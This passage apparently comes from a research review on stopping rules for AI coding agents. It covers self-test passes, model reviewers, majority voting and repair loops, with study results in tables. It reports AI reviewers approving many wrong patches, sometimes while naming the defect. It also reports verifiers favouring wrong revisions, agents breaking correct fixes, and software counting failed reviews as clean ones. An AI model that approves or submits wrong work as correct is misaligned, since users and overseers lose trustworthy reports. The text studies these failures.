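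A team can measure r and u for its own agent from ordinary runs, since neither requires hidden tests. It might then predict the loss using δ from other agents. When Yang and colleagues tried this on each of nine combinations of model and scaffold in turn, the predictions for the second-pass rule were off by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the best simpler method. The difference was not statistically significant, and the prediction had the wrong sign for DeepSeek. A team would need to check whether at least some of its agent's later changes are correct before relying on such a rule.

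### How many wrong releases were avoidable

Submitting at the first passing self-test, rather than letting the agent finish, had a measured effect ranging from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.7. The loss is smaller than one might expect, given that about 30% of Yang and colleagues' runs with a passing self-test failed the hidden tests.

That alone doesn't prove that few of the wrong releases were avoidable, because repairs and breakages can cancel out. One has to count them separately. Yang and colleagues did so, under the original scoring, for 414 runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent that had a passing self-test:

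| Patch at the first pass | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 278 | 11 |
| Wrong | 3 | 122 |

Submitting at the first pass would have released 125 wrong patches. If the agent had continued, three of them (2%) would have become correct, but eleven correct patches would have become wrong. The original scoring missed some edits in final patches, so it may also have missed some repairs. Across the sets of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 25–34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a wrong patch at that point, and 2–6% had a wrong patch that later became correct. The extremes of these ranges imply that the agent later repaired between about 6% and 24% of the wrong patches.

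In SWE-agent, a higher share of the wrong releases was avoidable. After the first pass, 24 wrong patches became right and three right ones became wrong. The net gain of 21 in 386 runs is the 5.4 points in the first table. Based on the share of tasks solved, an estimated 74 to 113 patches were wrong at the first pass, depending on how the runs without any pass turned out, so roughly a fifth to a third of the wrong releases were avoidable.

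The agents in these runs usually had budget left but lacked evidence that anything was wrong. Yang and colleagues classified the first passing self-test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B by what it tested. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, although its copy did not yet include the tests added with the developers' fix. In those runs, 28% of the patches were wrong, compared with 40% when the agent had run other tests from the repository. When the rule counted only passes from tests with names related to the edited files, it ended fewer runs and the share solved did not improve.

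Where continuing a run would not have prevented the release of wrong code, another approach might have. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models repaired many of their silent misses once told that verification had failed. But starting again would have fixed few of the failures in Yang and colleagues' study, where a second independent run succeeded only 16% of the time after the first run of a task failed.

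With perfect knowledge of the hidden tests, one could cut 75% of Qwen3.6-27B's cost in mini-SWE-agent without solving fewer tasks. About half of that saving would come from stopping successful runs as soon as the patch is correct, and the rest from abandoning at the start the 30% of runs that never reach a correct patch. A rule that counts passes can't abandon those runs at the start, and it submits many of their patches as finished.

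### Asking, judging and training the agent

Asking an agent to judge for itself when it is done, without an outside rule, had little effect in tests by Yang and colleagues. The standard mini-SWE-agent prompt includes an instruction to test edge cases before submitting. They replaced it with an instruction to submit once the fix works and the relevant tests pass, which saved only 8.4% of the cost. They also asked Qwen3.6-27B, at its first passing self-test, whether it would submit now. It answered yes in 6–7% of 439 cases and usually ran its next check without answering. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, its patch was already correct.

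A fresh judge, which was the same model in a new conversation, stopped runs more often. It saw only the issue, the patch, and the command and output of the passing test. It ended 37% of runs and saved 14.0% of the cost, with a loss of 0.5 points under the original scoring. On the same runs, the second-pass rule saved 20.8% for the same loss. The judge needlessly continued the run for 160 of 272 patches that were already right.

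*EET* (2026) describes a system that compares the current patch with experience from past issues, both after an edit and after a test run, and stops the agent when a confidence score passes a threshold. Yang and colleagues did not run this system, so it is unclear whether it would do better than counting passes.

Training the model to submit at the second pass worked better than asking it to. Yang and colleagues took Qwen3.6-27B's own runs, cut them at the second pass on the same patch, and added a submission as the next step. They fine-tuned the model on 215 of these examples and 896 others where the correct step was to continue. Averaged over six repetitions of the training, the trained agent cost 30.0% less on 256 other tasks, and its solve rate was 1.2 percentage points lower. The repetitions ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2, so a loss of more than two points remains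 possible. In SWE-agent, the same method cut cost by 56.9% and lowered the solve rate by 3.2 points, close to the drop from applying the rule itself.

The agent's solve rate depended heavily on the stopping examples used in training. When Yang and colleagues placed the submissions at random earlier commands, the agent learned to give up and solved 2.2% of its tasks. When they placed the submissions at a typical time but not at a passing test, its solve rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than the properly trained agent's. Training without any stopping examples made the runs slightly more expensive.

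Another set of training examples used the training tasks' hidden tests to decide whether stopping at a pass was right. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent trained on these examples submitted without any passing self-test in about half of its runs on 178 tasks. In SWE-agent, an agent trained to stop at its first truly correct pass lost 4.5 points. A model can't reliably learn to stop on correct patches if nothing it observes distinguishes them from wrong ones. Even the agents trained on the second-pass rule submitted without a passing test more often than before, so whoever receives the code has less evidence than the rule would have required.

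All eight models were open ones that ran on local servers, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, so the rules' effect on frontier models is unknown. Smaller commercial models also keep working after they have a correct patch. Cim and colleagues found that a median of 54% of Claude Haiku 5.5's steps and 36% of GPT-6 Luna's came after that point in solved runs, but they did not test rules based on passing self-tests. Early stopping is not necessarily safer with a newer model. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.8-27B changed its patch after a first pass about as rarely as Qwen3.6-27B, but its net repair per change was 0.24, twice as high, so cutting off its later edits would lose more net repairs.

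## Stopping when reviewers or repeated answers agree

When tests are missing or weak, a scaffold can use a model's judgment instead. It can submit after a model approves the code in one review or in several consecutive reviews. It can also have a model write the program several times and submit if the versions behave alike. All three rules rely on agreement, and models can agree on a wrong program.

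### One approval

Under the self-approval rule, a model reviews its own work:

1. Write a candidate.
2. Give the model the task and the candidate, and ask whether the candidate is correct.
3. If it approves, submit the candidate.
4. If it objects and budget remains, revise the candidate and return to step 2.

The simplest way to stop on a reviewer's approval is to submit when the agent says it is finished, as in Gao and colleagues' repair loop. The reviewer can also be the same model in a fresh conversation, like the judge in Yang and colleagues' replays, or a different model. Unless the reviewer runs something, it sees only the text of the task and the code, so its approval is a prediction of how the code would behave.

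How the model checks the code matters a great deal. *QualityFlow* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that submits the first program its own checker approves. The paper compares two checkers, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the 500 programs that the model had written for MBPP in a single attempt, 95 of which were wrong.

One checker simply answered yes or no, and it rejected only 12 of the 95 wrong programs. The other used *imagined execution*, in which the model works through the code step by step on each example test and compares the result with the expected output. This second checker rejected 91 of the 95 and approved 93% of the correct programs. At these rates, a plain "yes" multiplies the odds that a program is right by about 1.05, while an approval after imagined execution multiplies them by about 22.

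A single attempt solved 81.0% of the MBPP problems. The whole system solved 94.2% with imagined execution but 78.8% with the yes/no checker, so using that checker was worse than submitting the first program.

MBPP favours self-approval because its example tests are also its scoring tests, so the checker only had to predict the outcome of tests it could read. When Hu, Zhou and colleagues scored the programs with the additional tests from EvalPlus, the system solved 79.9% of the problems and a single attempt solved 78.3%. The gain shrank from 13.2 points to 1.6, presumably because imagined execution on the example tests can't reveal errors that those tests don't trigger.

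Approvals also became less reliable after repeated attempts, as passing supplied tests does. With the older Claude 3 Opus, the share of approved programs that were wrong rose from 1.5% after a single attempt to 4.9% by the end of the workflow, after rounds of debugging and rewriting.

### How often current reviewers approve wrong patches

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured false acceptance with newer models on repository tasks. They took 90 patches that various agents had written for Django issues in SWE-bench Verified. All 90 passed the benchmark's original tests. They rechecked the results of Yu and colleagues' stronger tests and counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

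Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests, but could not access the internet or see the scoring tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches approved, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches not approved, high effort | An approval at high effort multiplies the odds by |
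|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% | 1.7 |

The last column is calculated from the other two high-effort columns. Even the best reviewer's approval only about doubles the odds that a patch is right. The stronger tests reject 16.7% of passing Django patches. If the same share of incoming patches is wrong, then 8.8% of the patches that Opus approves at high effort are still wrong.

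These reviewers did not write the patches, so the experiment does not strictly measure self-approval. It also uses only wrong patches that had already passed tests. Reviewers would probably catch more of the cruder errors that tests usually remove.

At low effort, some approvals involved almost no checking. Opus answered without any recorded reasoning in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews. It approved the patch in all 18, and six of those patches were wrong.

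Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. A model that later examined the wrong patches judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. Of the other 23 patches, the reviewers at high effort still approved between 35% (Opus) and 48% (Haiku). Twenty-three patches are too few for a firm estimate, and no person checked the model's judgements.

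Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the written feedback identified the defect that made the patch wrong. The reviewers may have approved these patches because they treated the defect as outside the scope of the issue. A scaffold that uses only the verdict would submit the patches despite the feedback.

Better evidence can help a reviewer more than a stronger model does. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), weaker models reviewed the work of stronger coding agents. When given unchecked structured evidence, the reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more correct patches. When given the official test results, five of six reviewers improved on both counts, and two classified all 122 held-out cases correctly. Agents don't have the official test results while they work,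 so the improvement shows what reviewers could do with decisive evidence, not how they would perform in practice.

### Several approvals in a row

If one approval is weak evidence, a scaffold can ask for more:

1. Ask for k separate reviews of the same candidate.
2. Submit the candidate if all k reviewers approve.
3. If any reviewer objects, revise the candidate and start the count again.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, recommends requiring several agents to agree before a change is signed off. It also warns that a model may miss the kinds of error it tends to make.

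Suppose each reviewer approves 30% of wrong candidates. If their errors are independent, three reviewers all approve a wrong candidate with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. But suppose a quarter of the wrong candidates rest on a misreading that every reviewer shares, so every reviewer approves them. To keep the average at 30%, each reviewer must approve 6.7% of the other wrong candidates. Requiring three approvals then lets through about 25% of all wrong candidates, and adding more reviewers barely lowers that figure.

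The formula for self-tests also applies here, with m = 25% and g = 6.7%. For k approvals it becomes

m + (1 − m)gᵏ.

More approvals reduce only the second term.

Extra reviewers also reject some correct candidates. The next table applies both assumptions to the invented example of 1,000 tasks, where 600 first candidates are correct. In the table, each reviewer independently approves 95% of the correct candidates.

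| Approvals required | Right candidates submitted | Wrong share of submissions, independent errors | Wrong share of submissions, shared misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 542 | 6.2% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 514 | 2.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 464 | 0.2% | 17.7% |

With the shared misreading, requiring two approvals instead of one slightly lowers the share of accepted code that is wrong. After that, nearly all the remaining wrong candidates are ones every reviewer accepts, so further reviews mostly remove correct code. With five approvals, the wrong share is slightly higher than with one.

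A wrong program has more chances to be accepted if the scaffold responds to an objection by requesting another review of the same candidate instead of revising it. If reviews are independent and each has a 30% chance of approving the program, the chance of three approvals in a row rises from 2.7% with exactly three reviews to about 15% with ten.

### How much reviewers' errors overlap

None of these studies stopped a coding agent after k approvals, so the effect of that rule has to be estimated from repeated and paired reviews. A second review by the same model seems to add very little information. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20, though with so small a sample the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

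Adding a reviewer that uses a different model helps somewhat more. Opus at medium effort approved 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort approved 28. If their errors had been independent, the expected number approved by both would be about 13. The published overlap implies that both approved 21. Requiring both approvals would therefore have lowered the false acceptance rate from Opus's 47% to 38%, rather than to the 24% expected with independent errors.

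The second reviewer would also have blocked some correct patches. Opus alone rejected two of the 35, and the pair would have rejected between four and six. Approval by both models multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 2.2 or 2.3, compared with 2.0 for Opus alone.

Part of this overlap arises because some wrong patches are harder for any reviewer to recognise. Shared training data may also contribute. Opus had apparently seen many of the official Django fixes. Given only the issue text, it reproduced every line of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues, not counting lines already in the text. At high effort, it approved 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled and 31% of those for the other issues.

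Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may accept a patch because the patch resembles a fix the model has memorized. This explanation is uncertain, because issues with memorized fixes could also be harder to review. If it is right, other models trained on the same public code could make the same mistake.

Opus and Haiku come from one company, and reviewers from different companies may overlap less. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, paired OpenAI's Codex with Claude in a pilot of 20 tasks. In each task, one agent answered a question about a real code base, on topics such as bugs, missing tests or security, and the other reviewed the answer. In 8 of the 20 tasks, the reviewer raised at least one point that would have substantially improved the answer.

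In the pilot, reviewers found a point judged to matter in 8 of 20 answers (40%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 64%). Claude found one in 2 of 10 Codex answers, and Codex found one in 6 of 10 Claude answers. This difference does not show which reviewer is better, because the tasks and their order differed between the two directions and a single Claude model judged which points mattered. The agents analysed code without changing it, so the 40% is not a rate of wrong patches. The pilot also did not include a second review by the same model, which would have shown how much using another company's model contributed.

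Song (2026), cited by Xu and Chen, planted errors in code and compared a reviewer from another model with a fresh reviewer from the same model. The two caught partly different errors. This suggests that each kind of review can catch errors the other misses, though planted errors may be easier to notice than a misreading of the task.

The pilot also exposed a more basic problem with counting approvals. Software can record a failed review as a clean one. An early version of Xu and Chen's system accepted a clean verdict even if only 1% of the material had reached the reviewer. A second fault let it count a cancelled review, and a third let it count a review whose process had ended with an error. Under a rule that submits when no reviewer objects, each fault would make a failed review count as an approval. An audit revealed the first fault, a simulation of broken reviews revealed the second,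 and a later test of the exact version in use revealed the third. Xu and Chen fixed all three.

### Review over several rounds

A reviewer often sees successive revisions of the same patch, and the review loop ends when the reviewer raises no more objections. The agent might have fixed every defect by then, or the reviewer might have lost track of one.

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, which tests how well models track defects across rounds of code review. It contains 2,269 review tasks from real pull requests in five programming languages, each with at least two rounds. In each round, the model receives the current changes and the discussion so far, and must list the defects and label each as new, still open, resolved or reopened. The reference list comes from the defects human reviewers raised.

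Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the seven models. On average, it found 63% of the defects, and 58% of the defects it reported were on the reference list. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.55. Its average score was 0.65 in the second round and 0.53 by the fifth. GPT-5.2's score fell less, from 0.60 to 0.57. Pull requests that need many rounds are probably harder to review from the start, so the longer history may not be the only cause of the decline.

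Four programmers examined why the models had failed to report defects. In 25% of cases, the model had stopped mentioning a defect that was still unresolved. In another 15%, it mistook a partial fix for a complete one, and in 6.5% it accepted the developer's claim without checking the code. In all three situations, the model stopped objecting while the defect remained, and a stopping rule would count that as approval.

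The models also mislabelled some of the defects they found. In 16% of these errors, they called an open defect resolved. The most common error, at 38%, was calling a resolved defect new, which would make the agent continue unnecessarily.

These figures don't translate directly into a false acceptance rate. About 65% of the defects in MCR-Bench concern documentation, layout, code structure or missing tests, so a model can miss a defect in a program that works. Also, none of the seven models is a current frontier model.

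### The most common answer

Repeated answers offer a way to check for agreement without a reviewer. In mathematics, a system can ask a model the same question many times and submit the answer that comes up most often. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, work out when such a system can stop asking:

1. Draw another answer from the model.
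2. Count how often each answer has appeared.
3. Calculate the probability that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often.
4. Stop and submit it once that probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%.

When there are only two possible answers, the rule is to stop once one answer leads by a set number of samples. If the model gives its more common answer 70% of the time, a lead of four is enough to stop at 95% confidence. In experiments on mathematics and reasoning questions, Huang and colleagues needed fewer samples than earlier methods to reach similar accuracy.

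The calculation concerns only which answer the model tends to give, so the lead of four is the same even if that answer is wrong. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the model's most common answer from the correct one. Its algorithm tests whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's single most common answer. The chance of wrongly certifying that answer is at most a chosen level ε, no matter when sampling stops.

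CITE requires two things before it issues a certificate. The chosen answer must have a large enough lead over the runner-up, and it must be more common than any answer that could plausibly still be unseen. To measure the lead, CITE uses a score of the form

(1 + λ)ᴺ(1 − λ)ᴹ,

where N and M count the appearances of the chosen answer and the runner-up, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The score must reach 3/ε. For ε = 5% the threshold is 60, and with λ = 0.5, eleven appearances against one give a score of 43, while twelve against one give 65. (CITE itself averages the score over several values of λ.)

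Suppose a model misreads a task in 80% of its attempts and every misreading leads to the same wrong output. With enough samples, CITE will certify that output. The certificate will still be valid, because CITE certifies only that an output is the most common one. Ota and colleagues call this guarantee "distinct from answer correctness".

The guarantee also assumes that every answer is drawn independently from the same distribution. Successive candidates in a coding agent's loop don't meet this assumption, because the model writes each one with the previous one in its context. To meet it, a scaffold would have to start a new conversation for each attempt.

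### When independently written programs behave alike

Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so for code the comparison has to use behaviour:

1. Have the model write m programs from the task description, each in a fresh conversation.
2. Generate many test inputs, for example by making random changes to a few known ones.
3. Run the programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs.
4. If the outputs always match, submit one of the programs. Otherwise keep working or abstain.

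No step requires the correct output. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) studied the comparison in steps 1 to 3 in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, but used it to estimate error rates and did not test it as a stopping rule. They define *incoherence* as the probability that two of a model's programs give different outputs on a random input, and *error* as the probability that one program gives a wrong output.

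If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong there. The probability of a disagreement therefore can't exceed the sum of the two programs' error probabilities:

incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

If a model's programs disagree on 20% of inputs, its error is at least 10%. The inequality gives no upper limit on the error. A model that writes the same wrong program every time has an incoherence of zero, but its error can be as high as 100%.

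Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, comparing the outputs of ten programs per task on 1,000 inputs. Among the tasks where a model made any errors, the programs disagreed on 69% of those in MBPP and 66% of those in HumanEval. On the remaining third, the programs agreed, so comparing them did not reveal the errors.

The programs always agree when none of them makes an error, so these rates imply that full agreement roughly triples the odds that the model makes no errors on a task. A pass in the invented example of supplied tests has a similar effect. Considerable error remained on tasks where the programs agreed. The average error on those tasks was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of this error may come from vague task descriptions, since all ten programs can follow a reasonable reading that differs from the reference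 solution's.

Sampling more programs raises the detection rate, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the rate was 40% with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Going from ten to fifty raised the cost for the whole benchmark from $9 to $44.

Greater variety among the programs also helps. *Temperature* controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0, with the number of programs fixed at ten, increased GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Lowering the temperature to get more consistent code would make the programs agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that the code is correct.

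Disagreement between programs is a reliable sign that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. If nine programs are right and one is wrong, a rule that requires full agreement may withhold a correct candidate. A scaffold could instead submit a program with the most common behaviour, but the programs that agree may still share a misreading of the task.

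## When further work repairs a patch and when it breaks it

Letting an agent keep working instead of submitting its patch helps on balance only if the extra work fixes more wrong patches than it breaks correct ones. That depends on how well the agent revises and how likely its patch is to be correct already.

### The expected gain from one more revision

Let b be the chance that the current candidate is right. By Papamarkou and colleagues' formula, one more revision changes it to b × (1 − break) + (1 − b) × fix. Subtracting b gives the expected gain:

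G(b) = (1 − b) × fix − b × break.

The first term is the chance of repairing a wrong candidate, and the second is the chance of spoiling a right one. They cancel at the *break-even point*,

b* = fix / (fix + break).

If a revision has a 20% chance of fixing a wrong patch and a 5% chance of breaking a correct one, revising helps only when the patch has less than an 80% chance of being right. One more revision raises a 60% chance to 65% but lowers a 90% chance to 87.5%. If an agent always revises, whatever its tests show, the chance that its patch is right moves toward 80%, whether it started higher or lower.

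An agent can do better by using evidence, such as test results, to choose which candidates to revise. In the invented example of 1,000 tasks, 690 first candidates passed the supplied tests, and 120 of those were wrong. Revising all 690 would fix 24 wrong candidates and break about 28 correct ones. Of the 310 that failed, 280 were wrong, and revising all 310 would fix 56 and break one or two. So the agent should submit after a pass and revise after a failure, even though 17% of its passing candidates are wrong. These figures assume that wrong candidates are equally easy to fix in both groups. Those that pass are probably harder to fix, because no failing test points to the error, so revising them would be even less worthwhile.

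The formula also fits Yang and colleagues' replays of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, where work after the first passing self-test fixed 3 of 125 wrong patches and broke 11 of 289 right ones. Treating the rest of each run as a single revision puts the break-even point at about 39% of patches being right, below the 70% that already were.

### What later edits did to correct patches

Cim and colleagues measured how patches change over the course of a run. A program between the agent and the model saved the patch after every step. After each run, the researchers ran the benchmark's official tests on every distinct patch. The agents never saw the results. The study covered five models on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, mostly in the OpenHands scaffold.

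The table covers four of the models and includes only runs that had a correct patch at some point.

| Model and benchmark | First edit already right | Patch stays right to the end | Breaks, then right again | Breaks, run ends wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 82% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Multilingual | 66% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 84% | 11% | 5% |
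| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, Pro | 38% | 79% | 17% | 4% |

The 38–82% range for the first edit excludes runs that never reached a correct patch, so it is not a success rate across all tasks. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Verified tasks, so its first edit was right on only about 36% of all tasks in that set.

In the same calculation, the share of tasks with a correct patch rose between the first edit and the end of the run from about 36% to 44% for Qwen3-Coder on Verified and from 16% to 22% on Multilingual. For Laguna-XS.2, it rose from about 41% to 56% on Verified and from 25% to 48% on Multilingual. Stopping each run at the best moment would have added at most another four percentage points. Continuing past the first edit therefore helped considerably on average, but the comparison overstates the benefit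 because a first edit may be only part of a planned fix, which the agent would not have submitted.

In every setting, agents restored more than half of the correct patches they broke. Some of these breaks may have been intermediate steps in a larger edit. Most steps after a correct patch couldn't break it, because 48–63% were checks and another 15–29% were spent reading the repository. Source edits made up 2–6% of the steps, except for Seed-OSS, at 19%.

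The published rates also imply that, for Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, only 1–8% of the failed runs ever had a correct patch to preserve. Cim and colleagues ran each task only once, and Seed-OSS solved few tasks, so the figures for individual settings are rough.

### Correct fixes lost during a run

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs by seven models with the developers' fixes. In SWE-agent and OpenHands, the five stronger models had edited the right functions in 60–69% of their failed runs.

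The researchers sorted 914 such failures from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified by cause. They labelled 363 of them (39.7%) *coherence collapse*, meaning the agent reached the right code and then overwrote its work or kept changing it. In a smaller set of tasks in four languages, the share was 32.3%.

In most of the 363 cases, there is no evidence that the agent had a correct fix and lost it, although the name suggests this. In 266 of them, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of the edits survived, but those edits may all have been wrong. In the other 97, an earlier edit resembled the developers' fix and a later one overwrote or spoiled it. The earlier edit matched the developers' fix exactly in five of these cases and nearly matched it in 25.

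Kim and colleagues ran the official tests on the five exact matches, and all five passed. That is 0.3% of the 1,607 failed runs they could analyse in this set-up. The true share is probably higher, because a correct patch can differ from the developers' version. Scoring every patch, as Cim and colleagues did, counts such losses better.

One of the five was a bug in Django that made a text field check its maximum length even when it had none. At step 34, Qwen3-32B made the same change as the developers. Fourteen steps later it tried to make that change again by replacing a larger block of code, and accidentally deleted a line that set another property of the field. The final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

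In a less drastic case, GPT-5 spoiled a partly finished fix in matplotlib, a plotting library. It first changed an import exactly as the developers had. A later edit looked up one attribute too many, and the tests failed.

Agents were no more likely to spoil a nearly correct fix in longer failed runs. When Kim and colleagues divided the 914 failures into four groups by length, this happened in 10–11% of each group, so a cap on run length would be a poor way to protect such fixes. Repeated failed edits accounted for 10.5% of the shortest runs and 52.9% of the longest, but those runs may be long because the agent couldn't find a fix.

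Kim and colleagues propose a checkpoint that freezes an edit once it passes the tests. The checkpoint would have preserved all five exact matches if the agent could have run the benchmark's tests, but those are hidden, so a scaffold would have to use self-tests instead. In Yang and colleagues' replays, restoring the last patch that had passed a self-test raised the share of tasks solved by only 0.3 percentage points.

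### Repeated bug-fixing without tests

An agent can do much worse if it revises without new evidence. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in C++ programs, which were 40 submissions to each of 20 contest problems, some right and some wrong. In each round, the model saw only the current program, without the problem statement, test results or earlier versions. It could answer that there were no bugs.

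The models either rewrote the whole file or replaced a single block of text to fix the most important bug. The table gives rates per round with the models' random sampling switched off. The fix probability comes from runs that started with a wrong program, and the break probability from runs that started with a right one. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and type of edit | Fix probability | Break probability | Break-even point |
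|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single block | 2.3% | 29.3% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, single block | 0.4% | 42.4% | 0.01 |

With single-block edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct should revise a program only if the program is at least 99% likely to be wrong. Whole-file edits did less harm, perhaps because the model could keep the program's logic consistent. With random sampling, whole-file edits rarely fixed a wrong program or broke a correct one.

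Many runs never settled on one program. In one run, Gemini changed the length of a piece of text from l − k + 1 to l − k on the grounds that the old formula was off by one, then changed it back in the next round for the opposite reason. Without a record of earlier versions, the model could not detect the repetition. Some of these cycles alternate between a right and a wrong program, so whether the final program is right depends on the round in which the budget runs out.

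Making a model less likely to edit doesn't solve the problem. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen's internal activations that tracked whether the model judged a program buggy. When they pushed the activations away from "buggy", the model stopped editing, so it kept every correct program but fixed none of the wrong ones.

These weak models had almost no feedback, so their break-even points don't apply to an agent that can run tests. Arimbur's repair loop is at the opposite extreme, because it revised a program only after the program had failed the scoring tests. All four models he tried on 50 LiveCodeBench problems improved, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Judged by the scoring tests, b was always zero, so a revision had nothing to break and the expected gain was the fix probability.

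*Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and cloud services, and found that further revision both repaired and broke it. In about a quarter of revisions, a check that had passed now failed. In 37% of these cases the check later passed again, usually after one more revision. The average pass rate reached 83.1% by the third revision and 83.4% by the fourth, then dipped to 82.6%. By that point repairs and regressions roughly balanced out, so further revisions mostly added cost.

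### Turning the formula into a stopping rule

A scaffold can use the gain formula to decide when to stop if it can estimate b and the two revision probabilities. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, build such a rule, VRR-Stop, for a loop in which a verifier judges each candidate and a repairer revises it. The rule requires the verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates and the repairer's fix and break probabilities.

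The rule works as follows:

1. Estimate the four probabilities in advance. The verifier's two come from repeated votes on the same candidates, without correct answers. The repairer's two come from at most 300 labelled pairs of candidates before and after a revision.
2. Ask the verifier eight times whether the current candidate is right.
3. Update b from the number of acceptances.
4. If G(b) is zero or negative, submit the candidate.
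5. Otherwise revise it, adjust b for the chance of a fix or a break, and return to step 2. After five revisions, submit whatever the loop has produced.

In step 3, an acceptance works like a passing test and multiplies the odds that the candidate is right by (1 − false rejection rate) / false acceptance rate. A rejection multiplies them by false rejection rate / (1 − false acceptance rate). In one mathematics experiment, the verifier accepted 36.4% of wrong answers and rejected 17.7% of right ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds by 2.3 and a rejection by 0.28.

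By this calculation, which treats the votes as independent, eight acceptances multiply the odds by nearly 700. Wu and colleagues describe independence as an approximation, and the figure is far too high if the votes repeat the same misjudgement. Repeated votes on code may add little to the first, since Claude Opus 5.5 never changed its verdict in Shen and colleagues' repeat reviews.

The rule also looks only one revision ahead. It therefore can't recognise a case where one revision would do harm but two would help.

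Wu and colleagues propose a fallback, VRR-Guard, for verifiers that can barely distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones. It keeps the first candidate unless a later one receives at least five more of the eight votes. This rule doesn't require estimates of the four probabilities, but it rejects some real improvements.

### How approval can rise while correctness falls

A scaffold that tracks only the verifier's approval may miss the damage that revisions do. If a share Q of candidates is right, the verifier accepts on average

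false acceptance + J × Q,

where J = 1 − false acceptance − false rejection. J measures how well the verifier separates right candidates from wrong ones, and a J of zero means that its votes carry no information.

Under this formula, approval falls whenever correctness falls, provided the error rates stay fixed and J is positive. If the verifier's error rates change during the loop, approval and correctness can move in opposite directions. When J is close to zero, a small change in those rates or chance variation is enough to cause this.

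Suppose 80% of patches are correct, and a verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 70% overall. If revision then lowers the share of correct patches to 60%, but makes the wrong ones more convincing so that the verifier accepts 60% of them, the overall acceptance rate rises to 72%.

Wu and colleagues traced one such case on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model correctly calculated a charge of 75 dollars, but the verifier accepted the answer in only four of eight votes. The repairer then changed it to 40 dollars, and the verifier accepted this wrong answer in six of eight votes.

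The researchers caused this deliberately by giving the repairer a corrupted copy of the problem that changed a charge every 10 minutes to one every 17 minutes. The verifier still saw the original. Across 500 problems in this stress test, 55% of runs included a revision that turned a right answer wrong, and the verifier accepted 24% of these revisions by majority vote.

### Results by setting

The table shows the share of correct final answers. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and MATH-500 has harder math problems than GSM8K.

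| Setting | No revision | Five forced revisions | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, intact problem | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted copy | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B, corrupted copy | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B, corrupted copy | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B, corrupted copy | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
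| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
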